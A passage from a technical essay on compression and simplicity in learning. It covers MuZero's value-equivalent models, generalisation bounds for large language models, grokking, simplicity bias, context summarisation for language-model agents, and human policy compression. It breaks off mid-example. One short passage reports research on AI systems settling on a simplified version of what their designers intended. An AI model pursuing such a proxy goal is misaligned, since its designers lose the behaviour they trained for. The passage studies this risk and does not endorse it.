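An internal model can also be simpler because it leaves out whatever doesn't affect reward. MuZero, which Dong and colleagues cite for its superhuman play in chess, Go, shogi and arcade games, has such a model. One network turns recent observations into a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third takes a hidden state and predicts its value and a good policy. MuZero plans by trying out sequences of actions in this model.

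Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced MuZero and trained its three networks together on sequences of real actions. The training loss compares predicted rewards, values and policies with targets from play and search, but has no term for reproducing observations. The model can therefore leave out a decorative background without increasing this loss.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues gave a general account of such models in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, let

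$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

A Bellman update is the expected reward of one step plus the discounted value of the next state. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if it gives the same Bellman update as the environment for every pair of a policy and a value function.

For example, suppose pulling a lever leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. The red room is worth 0 and the blue room 10. A model in which the lever always leads to a green room worth 5 gives the lever the correct expected value. If the red room's value then rises to 10, pulling the lever is worth 10, but the model still gives 5 because the green room's value has not changed. A model with the correct probabilities would give 10 once the red room's value was updated.

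A model that has to be right for more value functions can differ less from the true environment. With three rooms and known rewards, three linearly independent value functions are enough to determine the probabilities. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as the sets of policies and functions grow, until only the true environment remains. A model can therefore be much simpler than the world if it serves one task, but not if it has to serve every possible task.

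Models that reconstruct observations make the opposite trade-off. The Dreamer agents of Hafner and colleagues learn a hidden state from which a network can reconstruct the image and predict the reward. If the reward changes, what the model has learned about movement and objects may still be useful. But such a model uses capacity to represent anything that fills the screen, including the film on the robot's television. It may also fail to represent a small but important object, such as the ball in Pong, because that object covers only a few pixels.

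Experiments with MuZero confirm part of this account. In *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues found that its model could not accurately evaluate policies unlike those that had produced its data. This limits how much planning can improve on the current policy, even when the task stays the same. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), Anand and colleagues found that MuZero did better on new Procgen levels when it was also trained to capture structure in the observations. But training this richer model didn't consistently help with new robot-arm tasks.

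Predicting value can also require more detail than acting well. Raileanu and Fergus give an example from Ninja, one of the Procgen games, where the agent earns 10 for reaching the end of a level. Two levels begin the same way, and the best first action in both is to move right. But one takes 24 steps and the other 50, so with a discount factor of 0.99 their starting values are about 7.9 and 6.1. The agent can't see how long a level is, so the easiest way to predict the difference is to memorise that the short level has a black background and the long level has a blue one.

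When one network both chooses actions and predicts values, the policy may come to depend on the background too. Raileanu and Fergus trained agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels predicted values less accurately by the end of training, but scored higher on new levels. Using a separate network to predict values improved scores on new levels, provided that the policy network was also trained to predict something else. Raileanu and Fergus used the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. The advantage depends less on the length of the level than the value does. In this case, a state that preserves only the best action generalises better than one that preserves values.

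### Short descriptions of large language models

The Occam bound depends on how many bits it takes to write down the trained model. For a language model with billions of parameters, that number can be far smaller than the parameter count suggests.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained short descriptions by restricting what training could change. In simplified form, the weights are

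$$\theta=\theta_0+Pw.$$

A short program can regenerate the random starting weights $\theta_0$ and the fixed matrix $P$ from a seed, so the description needs only the much shorter list $w$, rounded to a few bits per number. They combined this with a method that requires the change to each weight matrix to have low rank.

The smallest GPT-2 model has 124 million parameters, which take about 2 billion bits to store at 16 bits each. If the training data contain eight million independent documents, the Occam bound allows a gap of more than 9 between the error rates on training documents and new ones, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. If $w$ has 20,000 numbers of 5 bits each, the description takes 100,000 bits and the allowed gap is about 0.07.

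The restriction makes the model fit worse, so the final guarantee is still weak. Lotfi and colleagues could guarantee that a GPT-2 model of this size needs no more than about 12 bits to encode each token of new text. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary takes 15.6 bits, so the bound proves that the compressed model learned something general. It doesn't prove that the model writes well, since an ordinary GPT-2 model of the same size needs only 4 or 5 bits.

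Generalisation bounds for larger language models need a different way of counting data, so Lotfi and colleagues treat each token as a data point in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024). Tokens in the same document depend on one another, so their proof compares the model's error on each token with its expected error given the tokens before it.

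For a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 2 bits each and two trillion training tokens, the simple Occam formula allows a gap in error rate of about 0.16 if every token counts. If only documents count, and each has 1,000 tokens, it allows about 4.9. Using the token-based method and existing ways of rounding weights, Lotfi and colleagues obtained meaningful bounds for models as large as Llama 2 70B, which people use in practice.

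The guarantee is also narrower because it covers only fresh draws of the next token after contexts in the training data. It doesn't cover a new kind of document, or an agent whose actions lead it into contexts not in that data.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) asked in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* why larger models should have tighter bounds. To use computation efficiently, models are commonly trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At 4 bits per parameter, the description then takes 0.2 bits per token, so the simple formula allows a gap of about 0.26 at every size. Their bound improves with size because a larger model's loss varies less from token to token and rounding its weights to a given number of bits does less damage. They conclude that the amount of information a model absorbs grows more slowly than its number of parameters.

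These bounds show that a huge network can be simple relative to its data, but they don't establish that simplicity caused it to generalise, since other properties could also explain its performance.

### From memorising to generalising

Some small networks first memorise their training data and learn the general rule much later. Power and colleagues named this delay "grokking" in 2022. It lets researchers compare a memorised solution with a general one in the same network, when both fit the training data equally well.

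In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers. Memorising those answers in a table would take about 26,000 bits, whereas the rule fits on one line. The network soon got nearly all the training pairs right while failing on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose sharply.

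Nanda and colleagues examined the final network's weights and found that it represents numbers as waves of a few frequencies and adds them with trigonometric identities. During training, the network's reliance on those frequencies increased well before its accuracy on new pairs did. The general solution had been growing alongside the memorised one, and accuracy on new pairs jumped when training removed the memorised one. The sum of the network's squared weights fell steeply during this last phase.

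The size of the weights is only a rough measure of complexity. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), DeMoss and colleagues estimated description length more directly, by compressing networks as far as possible without much change in their training performance. The compressed size rose while the networks memorised and fell as they began to generalise, but it stayed high in networks that never generalised.

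This is some of the clearest evidence linking a simpler solution to better performance on new data, because the two change together within one network. But pressure for simplicity may not always be the cause. The network Nanda and colleagues trained did not grok without enough weight decay, but Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, produced grokking without any such penalty. In their account, the network first fits the data using its initial features and only later learns better ones. Most of these experiments also use small problems with an exact rule, which real data often lack.

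### More parameters than data

The main objection to the case for simplicity is that the most successful networks are very large. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks can fit 50,000 photographs perfectly even if the labels are random. The same networks generalise well when the labels are real, so their capacity to memorise can't explain whether they will generalise.

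As a model grows, its error on new data can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern in several kinds of network, most clearly when some training labels were wrong. The error peaks near the size at which the model can just fit all the training data.

Linear regression shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has $p$ weights, one for each of $p$ independent random inputs of equal variance, and trains on 100 examples with a noise variance of 1. If many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, the method chooses the one with the smallest sum of squares. The noise in the training data then adds the following amounts to the expected squared error on new data:

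| Number of weights | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error added by noise | 1.02 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 1.01 | 0.11 |

A model with close to 100 weights has almost no freedom in how it fits the noise and may need huge weights to do so, whereas one with 1,000 can spread the same adjustment over many small weights. In this example, the added error equals the sum of the squares of the weights that the noise produces, so that sum rises and falls with the error even as the number of weights keeps rising.

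In *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that the number of parameters is the wrong measure of simplicity. A flexible model can represent complicated solutions and still tend towards simple ones. For example, a polynomial with many terms does this if training penalises the higher powers more heavily. Wilson calls this tendency a soft inductive bias, and argues that older theories, including the Occam bound, already explain why such models generalise.

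One alternative measure is effective dimensionality, which counts only the directions in which the data strongly constrain the parameters:

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}.$$

Each $\lambda_i$ measures how sharply the training loss curves in one direction, and $\alpha$ sets the threshold. If a model has 1,000 parameters, with a curvature of 100 in ten directions and 0.01 in the other 990, its effective dimensionality at $\alpha=1$ is about 20. Maddox, Benton and Wilson reported in 2020 that effective dimensionality, unlike the parameter count, can track the second fall in error in neural networks.

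A reinforcement learning experiment partially tests Wilson's reply. In *SimBa*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) trained agents to control simulated humanoid robots and enlarged the agents' networks from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters. Performance got worse as a plain network grew, but it kept improving with a network called SimBa. SimBa standardises its inputs and the scale of its internal signals, and it has a direct path that can pass its input to the output almost unchanged.

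To measure simplicity, Lee and colleagues fed a grid of inputs to untrained networks and checked how rapidly the outputs varied across the grid. SimBa's outputs varied more slowly than those of the other designs, and designs with slower variation gained more from extra parameters. This supports the claim that a network's built-in biases matter more than its size. But this is a correlation across a few designs, and the design changes that slow the variation also make training more stable. Lee and colleagues also tested the agents on their training tasks, so the experiment measures learning speed more than performance on new tasks.

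Researchers must choose their measure of simplicity before they see the results, just as they must with the language in the Occam bound. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Yiding Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image networks and compared over 40 measures. Several measures from theoretical bounds, including some based on the size of the weights, failed to predict which networks would generalise better. Measures of how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly were more successful.

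A preference for small weights does not always help. In the regression example, if all 1,000 inputs matter equally, the method also loses 90% of the true signal, because 100 examples can cover only a tenth of the directions. Extra parameters are harmless only if the simple solutions the model tends to learn are close to the right one.

### When the simplest feature is the wrong one

That condition can fail even when the training data contain a better solution. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues joined images of a handwritten 0 or 1 to photographs of a car or a truck, so that each half revealed the label. The trained networks relied almost entirely on the digit. Replacing the photographs with random ones didn't change the networks' accuracy, but replacing the digits with random ones reduced it to about the level of guessing.

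In other tests with artificial data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when a more complex one predicted the label better. This caused unnecessary errors on new data of the same kind as well as on data that had changed. Combining several networks didn't reliably help, because they tended to use the same feature.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a theoretical reason why learning might favour a simpler solution that fits less well. For a Bayesian learner with $n$ examples, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lowest

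$$n\,\ell+\lambda\ln n,$$

where $\ell$ is its average loss and $\lambda$ measures its complexity near that solution. Suppose the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.01, but its complexity is lower by 10. The learner then prefers the simple solution until it has about 9,100 examples. After that, the better fit outweighs the extra complexity.

The paper concerns AI systems that learn a simplified version of what their designers intended. Under this theory, training could settle on the simpler solution even if the data favour the intended one in the long run. But the formula describes Bayesian learning with many examples, and networks learn by gradient descent, which may not follow it. The argument identifies a possible cause but doesn't measure how often it operates.

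Later experiments suggest that the damage is sometimes easy to repair. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found in 2022 that image networks which relied on a misleading background had often learned the useful features as well. Retraining only the last layer on a small set of images in which the background no longer predicted the label was enough to make the networks use those features. In such cases, the network's state still contains the better information, and only the last layer fails to use it. Shah and colleagues' networks were more extreme, since their outputs hardly responded to the complex feature.

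The best degree of simplicity also depends on the task. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues (2025) used a learning procedure to choose the activation function, which shapes how each unit responds to its input. For image tasks, the procedure found functions almost identical to the standard ones. For tables of data, some regression problems and cases where a misleading shortcut was available, it found functions that favour more complex solutions, and these worked better than the standard ones. The same was true of grokking tasks, although the rules in those tasks have very short descriptions. A rule that is short to write may still count as complex for a network biased towards outputs that vary smoothly.

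### What a limited observer can learn

Measures of simplicity usually ignore the work needed to find a pattern. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, the paper that used AlphaZero as an example, Finzi and colleagues define a measure that takes it into account. They consider only models that run within a fixed time limit and choose the one that minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

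This is the minimum description length principle with a time limit, where $|P|$ is the length of the model's program and $X$ is the data. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure an observer can extract in that time. The second term measures what still looks random to the observer.

The output of a secure pseudorandom generator shows how much the time limit matters. Suppose the generator expands a 128-bit key into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could find the key and describe the output with the key and a short program. An observer with limited time can do no better than treat the bits as coin tosses, so for that observer the data have a million bits of apparent randomness and almost no epiplexity.

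One way to estimate epiplexity is to add up a network's excess loss during training. The network needs more bits per token early in training than at the end, and the total excess is roughly how much it has learned. If its loss falls steadily from 5 to 3 bits per token over the first billion tokens and then stays there, the excess averages 1 bit per token over those tokens, for a total of about a billion bits. Networks trained on two different data sets could reach the same final loss and still have learned very different amounts.

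Finzi and colleagues report that their estimates of epiplexity differ between sources of data and track performance on later tasks. Changing the order or form of the data can also raise epiplexity and improve performance on data of a different kind. This complicates the case for small models, because an agent that will face many tasks may benefit from a model with more structure than its current task requires.

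However, epiplexity also counts structure that is useless to the agent, such as the plot of the film on the robot's television.

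## Language-model agents that summarise their own history

By default, a language-model agent keeps its whole history, including text it will never need again, such as files it has finished with and searches that found nothing. The program that runs the agent adds every action and observation to the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes, and the model rereads all of it at each step. The agent is therefore a full-history agent until the text outgrows the context window, the longest input the model accepts.

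### Ways to keep the context short

A window keeps the last few steps and drops everything older. Context summarisation replaces old steps with a shorter text, usually once the context passes a set length. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, express this rule for a context $Z_t$ and a limit of $B$ tokens as

$$Z_{t+1}=\begin{cases}Z_t\oplus(A_t,O_{t+1}) & \text{if this fits within } B\\ C\big(Z_t\oplus(A_t,O_{t+1})\big) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

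where $\oplus$ adds text to the end and $C$ is the summariser, usually a language model. Each summary is part of the input to the next one, so a mistake can persist.

An agent can also save notes in files and look them up later. The files are still part of its agent state, so saving notes this way reduces how much the model reads at each step but not how much the agent retains. Finally, an agent can keep a record that it updates after every observation instead of building up a history.

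Commercial services mostly summarise an agent's history when the context reaches a set length. Anthropic's *Compaction*, part of the 2026 documentation for its Claude models, gives a default threshold of 150,000 tokens. At that point Claude writes a summary, and the service drops all earlier messages. In an example from Anthropic's *Context editing*, a conversation of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to between 2,000 and 3,000. The context then grows back towards the threshold, so in a very long task with the default setting, the model reads an average of about 75,000 tokens per step.

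A milder method on the same page replaces old tool results, such as the contents of files, with a placeholder and by default keeps the latest three. If Claude has memory files, it gets a warning first and can save what it needs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* describes a similar warning in Inspect, the institute's software for testing models. By default, Inspect compresses the context when it fills 90% of the window.

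People can read Claude's summaries to check what they contain, but the service described in OpenAI's *Compaction* returns an encrypted item that they can't read.

### What a record has to preserve

Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, searched for good state-update functions while keeping the language model fixed. Each function is a short Python program, $\phi$, that updates the agent's record. The model sees the task instructions and the record, but not the history.

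Let $J(\phi)$ be the agent's success rate with program $\phi$, $J_{\text{full}}$ its success rate with the full history, and $T(\phi)$ the average number of tokens it reads per step. The search aims to solve

$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi)-\lambda T(\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\phi)\ge(1-\epsilon)J_{\text{full}},\quad T(\phi)<T_{\text{start}},$$

where $T_{\text{start}}$ is the number of tokens used by the simple program that the search starts from. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so a program may lose up to a tenth of the full-history agent's success rate. With $\lambda=0.0005$, saving 100 tokens per step is worth five percentage points of success within that limit.

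A stricter requirement would be for the agent to behave as it does with the full history. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy. Over an episode of $N$ steps, the total difference in behaviour is

$$B(\phi)=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid H_t),\,\pi(\cdot\mid X_t)\big)\big],$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions. The expectation is over the histories that arise when the agent uses the record. Chittepu and colleagues prove that

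$$J_{\text{full}}-J(\phi)\;\le\;|J_{\text{full}}-J(\phi)|\;\le\;B(\phi).$$

The second inequality holds because an action's value is its chance of eventual success, which lies between 0 and 1. Changing the action probabilities at one step by a total variation of 0.01 therefore changes the chance of success by at most 0.01, and these changes add up over the episode.

Each quantity gives a criterion for a good-enough record, and any record that meets a stricter criterion also meets the looser ones. Limiting $B(\phi)$ is the strictest. To keep it below 0.074 over 40 steps, the action probabilities would have to differ by less than 0.2% per step on average, which would rule out an agent that searches the same cupboards in a different order. Limiting the absolute difference in success allows the agent to behave differently but rules out large improvements. For example, the full-history agent solved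 74% of one set of tasks and the agent with a learned record solved 85%. This 11-point difference exceeds a limit of 7.4 points, a tenth of 74%. Chittepu and colleagues limit only the loss, so this record meets their criterion.

The loosest criterion can allow the smallest record, but it also guarantees the least, because it preserves only how often one particular agent succeeds at one kind of task, not the model of the environment or the values of actions.

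### Searching for an update program

For each kind of task, the search starts with a program that simply adds every step to a list. It then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks one or two promising programs from a population of up to eight.
2. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compares the agent's attempts using those programs with its attempts using the full history, and writes a new program.
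3. The agent tries each training task once with the new program.
4. If the program breaks either constraint, Luna looks for what the record left out and revises the program, up to three times.
5. The best version joins the population.

The search ran for ten rounds on each household task and five on each science task. Luna's first program met both constraints in only two of the ten task families. In total, the searches improved on the best program so far 26 times, and 16 of those improvements came from revisions in step 4.

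One attempt at each training task is a noisy test, so the test on new tasks is essential. Each household family had 12 training tasks. If the full-history agent solves all 12, a program passes by solving at least 11. A program with a true success rate of only 80% would do that about 27% of the time.

### What one program remembers

In one family of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a household, the agent must find an object and put it somewhere else. The learned program for this family has 278 lines and stores up to 11 pieces of information, including the agent's location, what it is holding and which places it has already searched.

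Suppose the task is to put a mug on a desk. When the agent reaches a cabinet and sees only a plate, the program records the agent's location, marks the cabinet as searched and discards the description. When the agent sees the mug and is empty-handed, the program stores the mug's location, changes the phase from "search" to "pickup" and deletes the list of places left to search.

The agent reads an average of 82 tokens per step with this record and 281 with the full history. A window of about the same length as the record holds only the last two steps, so the agent forgets where it has already looked. Averaged over three runs, the agent solved 96% of new tasks with the record and 70% with the window.

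Chittepu and colleagues tested which information matters by hiding parts of the records from the agent while the programs kept updating them. Hiding the information about progress lowered success by 36 points, and hiding the list of searched places lowered it by 29. In the cleaning tasks, hiding which objects were already clean lowered success from 73% to 4%, because the agent kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of steps. The agent's written reasoning rarely mentions progress, so it is a poor guide to what information the agent needs. Hiding the goal made no measurable difference, because the task instructions already state it.

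### Results on ten families of tasks

Chittepu and colleagues tested six families of household tasks from ALFWorld and four families from ScienceWorld, which simulates simple science experiments. They compared the learned programs with a summariser that follows fixed instructions and with Kang and colleagues' *ACON* (2025). ACON also uses a language model to write summaries, but first improves its instructions by comparing successful and failed attempts. The table gives success rates on new tasks from a single run.

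| Family | New tasks | Full history | Learned program | Fixed summariser | ACON | Input with the learned program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | 47 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.00 | −71% |
| Look in Light | 19 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.83 | −17% |
| Clean & Place | 46 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −53% |
| Heat & Place | 27 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.25 | −69% |
| Cool & Place | 34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.83 | −70% |
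| Two Objects | 29 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.42 | −7% |
| Lifespan | 12 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | −48% |
| Forces | 12 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 | +5% |
| Classification | 16 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.38 | −57% |
| Genetics | 12 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −38% |

Over three runs on all 254 tasks, the agent's success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher with the learned programs than with the full history (95% interval −1.8 to +5.3), and 10.0 points higher than with a window of about the same length (5.9 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the programs don't lower success much on average, but weaker evidence about any one family, especially those with only 12 new tasks. The intervals also don't account for how much the programs might change if the search were repeated, because each family had only one search.

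For the Forces family, the search found no compact record, and its program just keeps the last 40 steps. Episodes end after 40 steps, so this record contains the same information as the full history. The apparent jump from 42% to 75% is therefore chance, which shows how noisy a test with 12 tasks is. The full-history agent scored 42%, 92% and 58% in three runs. The program for Two Objects also just keeps a long window of recent steps, which is why it saves so little.

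ACON's results in this comparison may be even less certain than they appear in the table. All six of its household scores are multiples of one twelfth, and a score of 0.25 isn't possible on 27 tasks, so ACON was probably tested on only 12 tasks per family. Solving 3 of 12 Heat & Place tasks would still be far worse than the full-history agent's 20 of 27. But Chittepu and colleagues had to re-implement ACON for these environments, so its designers might have got better results.

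All these histories are short, averaging between 260 and 561 tokens per step. A test in BabyAI, where an agent looks for objects in a grid of nine rooms for up to 576 steps, is closer to the long histories that summaries are meant for. The full history grew by about 49 tokens per step and reached 27,500, while the learned record stayed at about 250, reducing the average input by 95%. The record tracks the agent's position by counting its moves and notes where the agent last saw the target.

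The two agents' success rates on 50 new BabyAI tasks did not differ to a statistically significant degree ($p=0.18$). However, the test can give that value only if one agent completed at least five more tasks than the other, a gap of at least ten percentage points, so the result doesn't rule out a substantial loss.

Each program is also specific to its family, and someone has to tell the agent which one to use. The programs depend less on the language model. When a different model, Qwen-3.5-397B, used the household programs unchanged, its success was 1.5 points lower than with the full history (interval −5.9 to +2.5).

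### Learning when to compress

A learned program discards most of each observation immediately, but some details are useful only for a while. An agent debugging code needs the full error message until it finds the cause, and afterwards a one-line note may be enough. In *StateComp*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect when a summary can safely replace a past step.

A language model created training data for a classifier by labelling past steps at successive points in recorded tasks. A step counted as replaceable only if the agent already had everything it would still need from that step. Only 6% of the 244,526 labels marked a step as replaceable. During a task, the classifier scores each past step given the agent's current situation, and a summary replaces any run of at least four high-scoring steps that contains at least 1,000 tokens.

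On 260 office, coding, security and web tasks, this method reduced total tokens by 52%, from 698 million to 333 million, while the average reward went from 0.699 to 0.703. In a comparison on 40 of these tasks, several simpler methods used more tokens than the full history:

| Method | Average reward | Total tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.675 | 75.5 |
| Window of 5 steps | 0.564 | 118.1 |
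| Window of 20 steps | 0.687 | 80.8 |
| Summary every 5 steps | 0.702 | 94.9 |
| ACON, core version | 0.633 | 56.1 |
| StateComp | 0.715 | 43.8 |

An agent that forgets what it has done may repeat it, and the extra steps can cost more than the shorter context saves.

StateComp's token savings are hard to explain by the text it removed. Its summariser used only 77,000 tokens on the 40 tasks, including the text it read. Removing so little text could save 31.7 million tokens only if the agent would otherwise have reread each removed token about 400 times. The full-history agent used about 1.9 million tokens per task, so 400 calls would average less than 5,000 tokens each, which seems low for long office and coding tasks. Much of the saving may have come from the agent finishing in fewer steps, either because of the summaries or by chance.

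The classifier is also weak. At one very cautious setting, it found only about one in 900 of the steps that were safe to replace, yet 28% of the steps it selected were unsafe to replace. StateComp used 19% to 69% fewer tokens with all four of the other language models that Wang and colleagues tried, and average reward rose with all of them. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but doesn't show that good timing was the reason.

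### How summaries cause mistakes

Min and colleagues studied how agents act immediately after a summary replaces part of their history. They used AppWorld, where agents complete tasks by sending commands to simulated apps. At 590 points where a summary would replace earlier text, they restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions with either the original text or the summary. The summary caused the agent's next command to fail about one extra time in every nine continuations. Over the following actions, the agent also repeated earlier commands more often.

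In another test, Min and colleagues measured how far the agent's probabilities for its next action differed from those it gave with the full history. The average difference was 0.149 when the agent had an older summary and the original text of everything since, 0.233 when an updated summary replaced that recent text, and 0.289 when the recent text was missing. Summarising recent steps therefore preserved only about 40% of their effect on the agent's next action.

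Agents with summaries also had trouble recognising that they had finished. At the last step of a task, an agent with a tight context limit ended the task in 45% of samples with a summary, 67% with the full history and 77% with a window.

These results help explain why a plain window did as well as summaries, or slightly better, at limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. A window keeps the latest steps word for word, and an AppWorld agent can ask the apps again for anything it has lost. Under the tightest limit, the window no longer held enough, and its success rate fell to 42%, compared with 73% for summaries. A window would presumably do worse in tasks where the agent can't look up lost information.

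A summary can also make success less reliable without making a task impossible. With the full history, the agent solved 77% of the test tasks in both of two runs and 94% in at least one. With one version of ACON's instructions, these figures fell to 45% and 80%, and the average success rate fell from 86% to 62%. *ACON* reported only a small loss on AppWorld, but it mostly used GPT models, whereas Min and colleagues used MiniMax-M3 and limited the context to about 4,000 tokens.

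Better instructions for the summariser recovered part of the loss. Min and colleagues wrote several summaries of the same history, checked which led to fewer failed and repeated commands, and had a language model revise the instructions accordingly. This raised average success to 77%. A second model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, solved 84.5% of tasks with the same revised instructions, 82.7% with the full history, and 46% with the standard instructions from OpenClaw, an open-source agent program.

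None of these experiments measures how often a summary leaves out one of the user's instructions. Once a service removes earlier messages, the user's original request survives only if the summary repeats it. Under the default prompt in *Context editing*, the summary should therefore include the user's request, constraints and preferences, and any promises made to the user. Anthropic still advises against summaries for tasks that need precise recall of early details or the exact state of many variables. It is safer to keep instructions outside the summary, as Chittepu and colleagues do with the task description. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* also describes an option that keeps recent messages word for word, which should reduce the loss that Min and colleagues measured.

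### Does a shorter context improve accuracy?

Extra memory never hurts the ideal agents in the proofs, but language models are worse at ignoring what they don't need. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models often answered questions less accurately when the relevant passage was in the middle of a long input than near the beginning or end. A summary could be worthwhile even if tokens were free, provided accuracy falls enough as the context grows.

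Anthropic gives this as a reason for summarising and says that responses get worse as a conversation grows, but gives no figures. The agent experiments can't separate the effect of a shorter context from the effect of different content, because a summary changes both. An agent might gain from reading less and lose about as much from missing details.

The cases where a compressed agent did better are suggestive at most. Kimi's 1.8-point advantage with the improved instructions is about three of the 168 tasks, and the compressed agent did worse than the full-history agent on the hardest tasks, where the histories were longest. In the Genetics family, the agent solved 86% of tasks over three runs with either the learned record or a window of similar length, but 69% with the full history. This fits the idea that extra text distracts the agent, but there were only 12 tasks and the full histories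 were only about 400 tokens long.

A direct test would keep the useful information the same and vary only the amount of irrelevant text around it. It would also have to use current models, since those Liu and colleagues tested are several generations old.

### What the reported savings leave out

Studies measure savings in different ways, and most leave out some of the work of compressing:

| Study | Reported saving | What it leaves out |
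|---|---|---|
| ACON | 26–54% off the largest context | The summariser's tokens |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Up to 71% (household) or 57% (science) less input per step | The search, reported separately |
| Min and colleagues | Less than half the largest context on hard tasks | The summariser's tokens |
| StateComp | 52% fewer tokens in total | The classifier's reading |

Reducing an agent's largest context helps it stay within its window, but may not reduce the total number of tokens it uses. *ACON* acknowledges that writing summaries takes extra computation and time. Chittepu and colleagues leave out the tokens that ACON and the fixed summariser use to write summaries, so both methods use more tokens than the comparison shows. The researchers' own programs need no language model while the agent is running.

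StateComp's token total includes the summariser but not the classifier, which relies on a separate language model. That model reads up to 5,120 tokens for each past step it checks, so checking 50 steps once takes up to 256,000 tokens. It can be much smaller than the agent's model, so each token takes less compute.

The searches for all ten families used 17.7 million tokens to write and revise programs, plus 5,948 trial episodes. For Pick & Place, the search used 2.0 million tokens and the program saves about 200 per step, so the agent has to run for about 10,000 steps to save as many tokens as the search used, even without counting the trial episodes. In BabyAI, the search used 8.6 million tokens, but the program saves about 1.8 million per episode, so it saves more than the search used after five episodes.

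Some tokens also cost less than others. Many services store the keys and values for the beginning of a prompt and charge less to reuse them. Adding steps to the end of a history leaves the stored part valid, but if earlier text changes, the service must recompute everything after the change. *Context editing* therefore has a setting that clears old results only if this removes enough tokens to be worthwhile.

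A record that changes at every step gains little from this kind of storage. Suppose reusing a stored token costs a tenth as much as processing a new one. In BabyAI, the full-history agent then processes only about 49 new tokens per step at full price, while the agent with the record processes about 250. The record becomes cheaper only after about 40 steps. By step 576, it costs about an eleventh as much as the full history, although it contains less than a hundredth as many tokens.

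## Compression in people and animals

Researchers have to infer a person's or animal's limits from behaviour or brain activity, whereas the designer of a language-model agent can set a context limit and count the tokens it saves. A resource-rational explanation treats a choice as the best one available to someone with limited memory, time or attention. Researchers can test such an explanation by checking whether people make the particular errors that the proposed limit would produce.

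### Policy compression

Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, test an explanation of this kind. They measure how strongly a person's actions depend on the situation by the mutual information between the two, which they call policy complexity:

$$I(S;A)=\sum_s P(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log_2\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{P(a)}.$$

Here $P(s)$ is how often situation $s$ occurs, $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in that situation, and $P(a)$ is how often the person takes that action overall. Policy complexity is zero for someone who behaves the same way in every situation.

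In this theory, people maximise expected reward while keeping their policy complexity within a limit. If $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward of an action, the best policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{P(a)\,e^{\,b\,Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}P(a')\,e^{\,b\,Q(s,a')}}.$$

An action's probability is proportional to its overall frequency, $P(a)$, times $e^{bQ}$. The number $b$ rises with the limit. When $b$ is large, the choice depends mostly on reward, and when it is small, the person mostly does what they usually do. Because $P(a)$ itself depends on the policy, finding the solution requires calculating each from the other repeatedly until neither changes.

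Policy complexity counts only the information that affects the action, so it is at most the information that the agent state carries about the situation. It can be much less, because a person may remember much more than they use.

### A driver's habit

Suppose a driver can get to work by a bridge or a tunnel. The bridge is the right route on 80% of mornings and the tunnel on the other 20%. The right route is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The formula gives the following policies:

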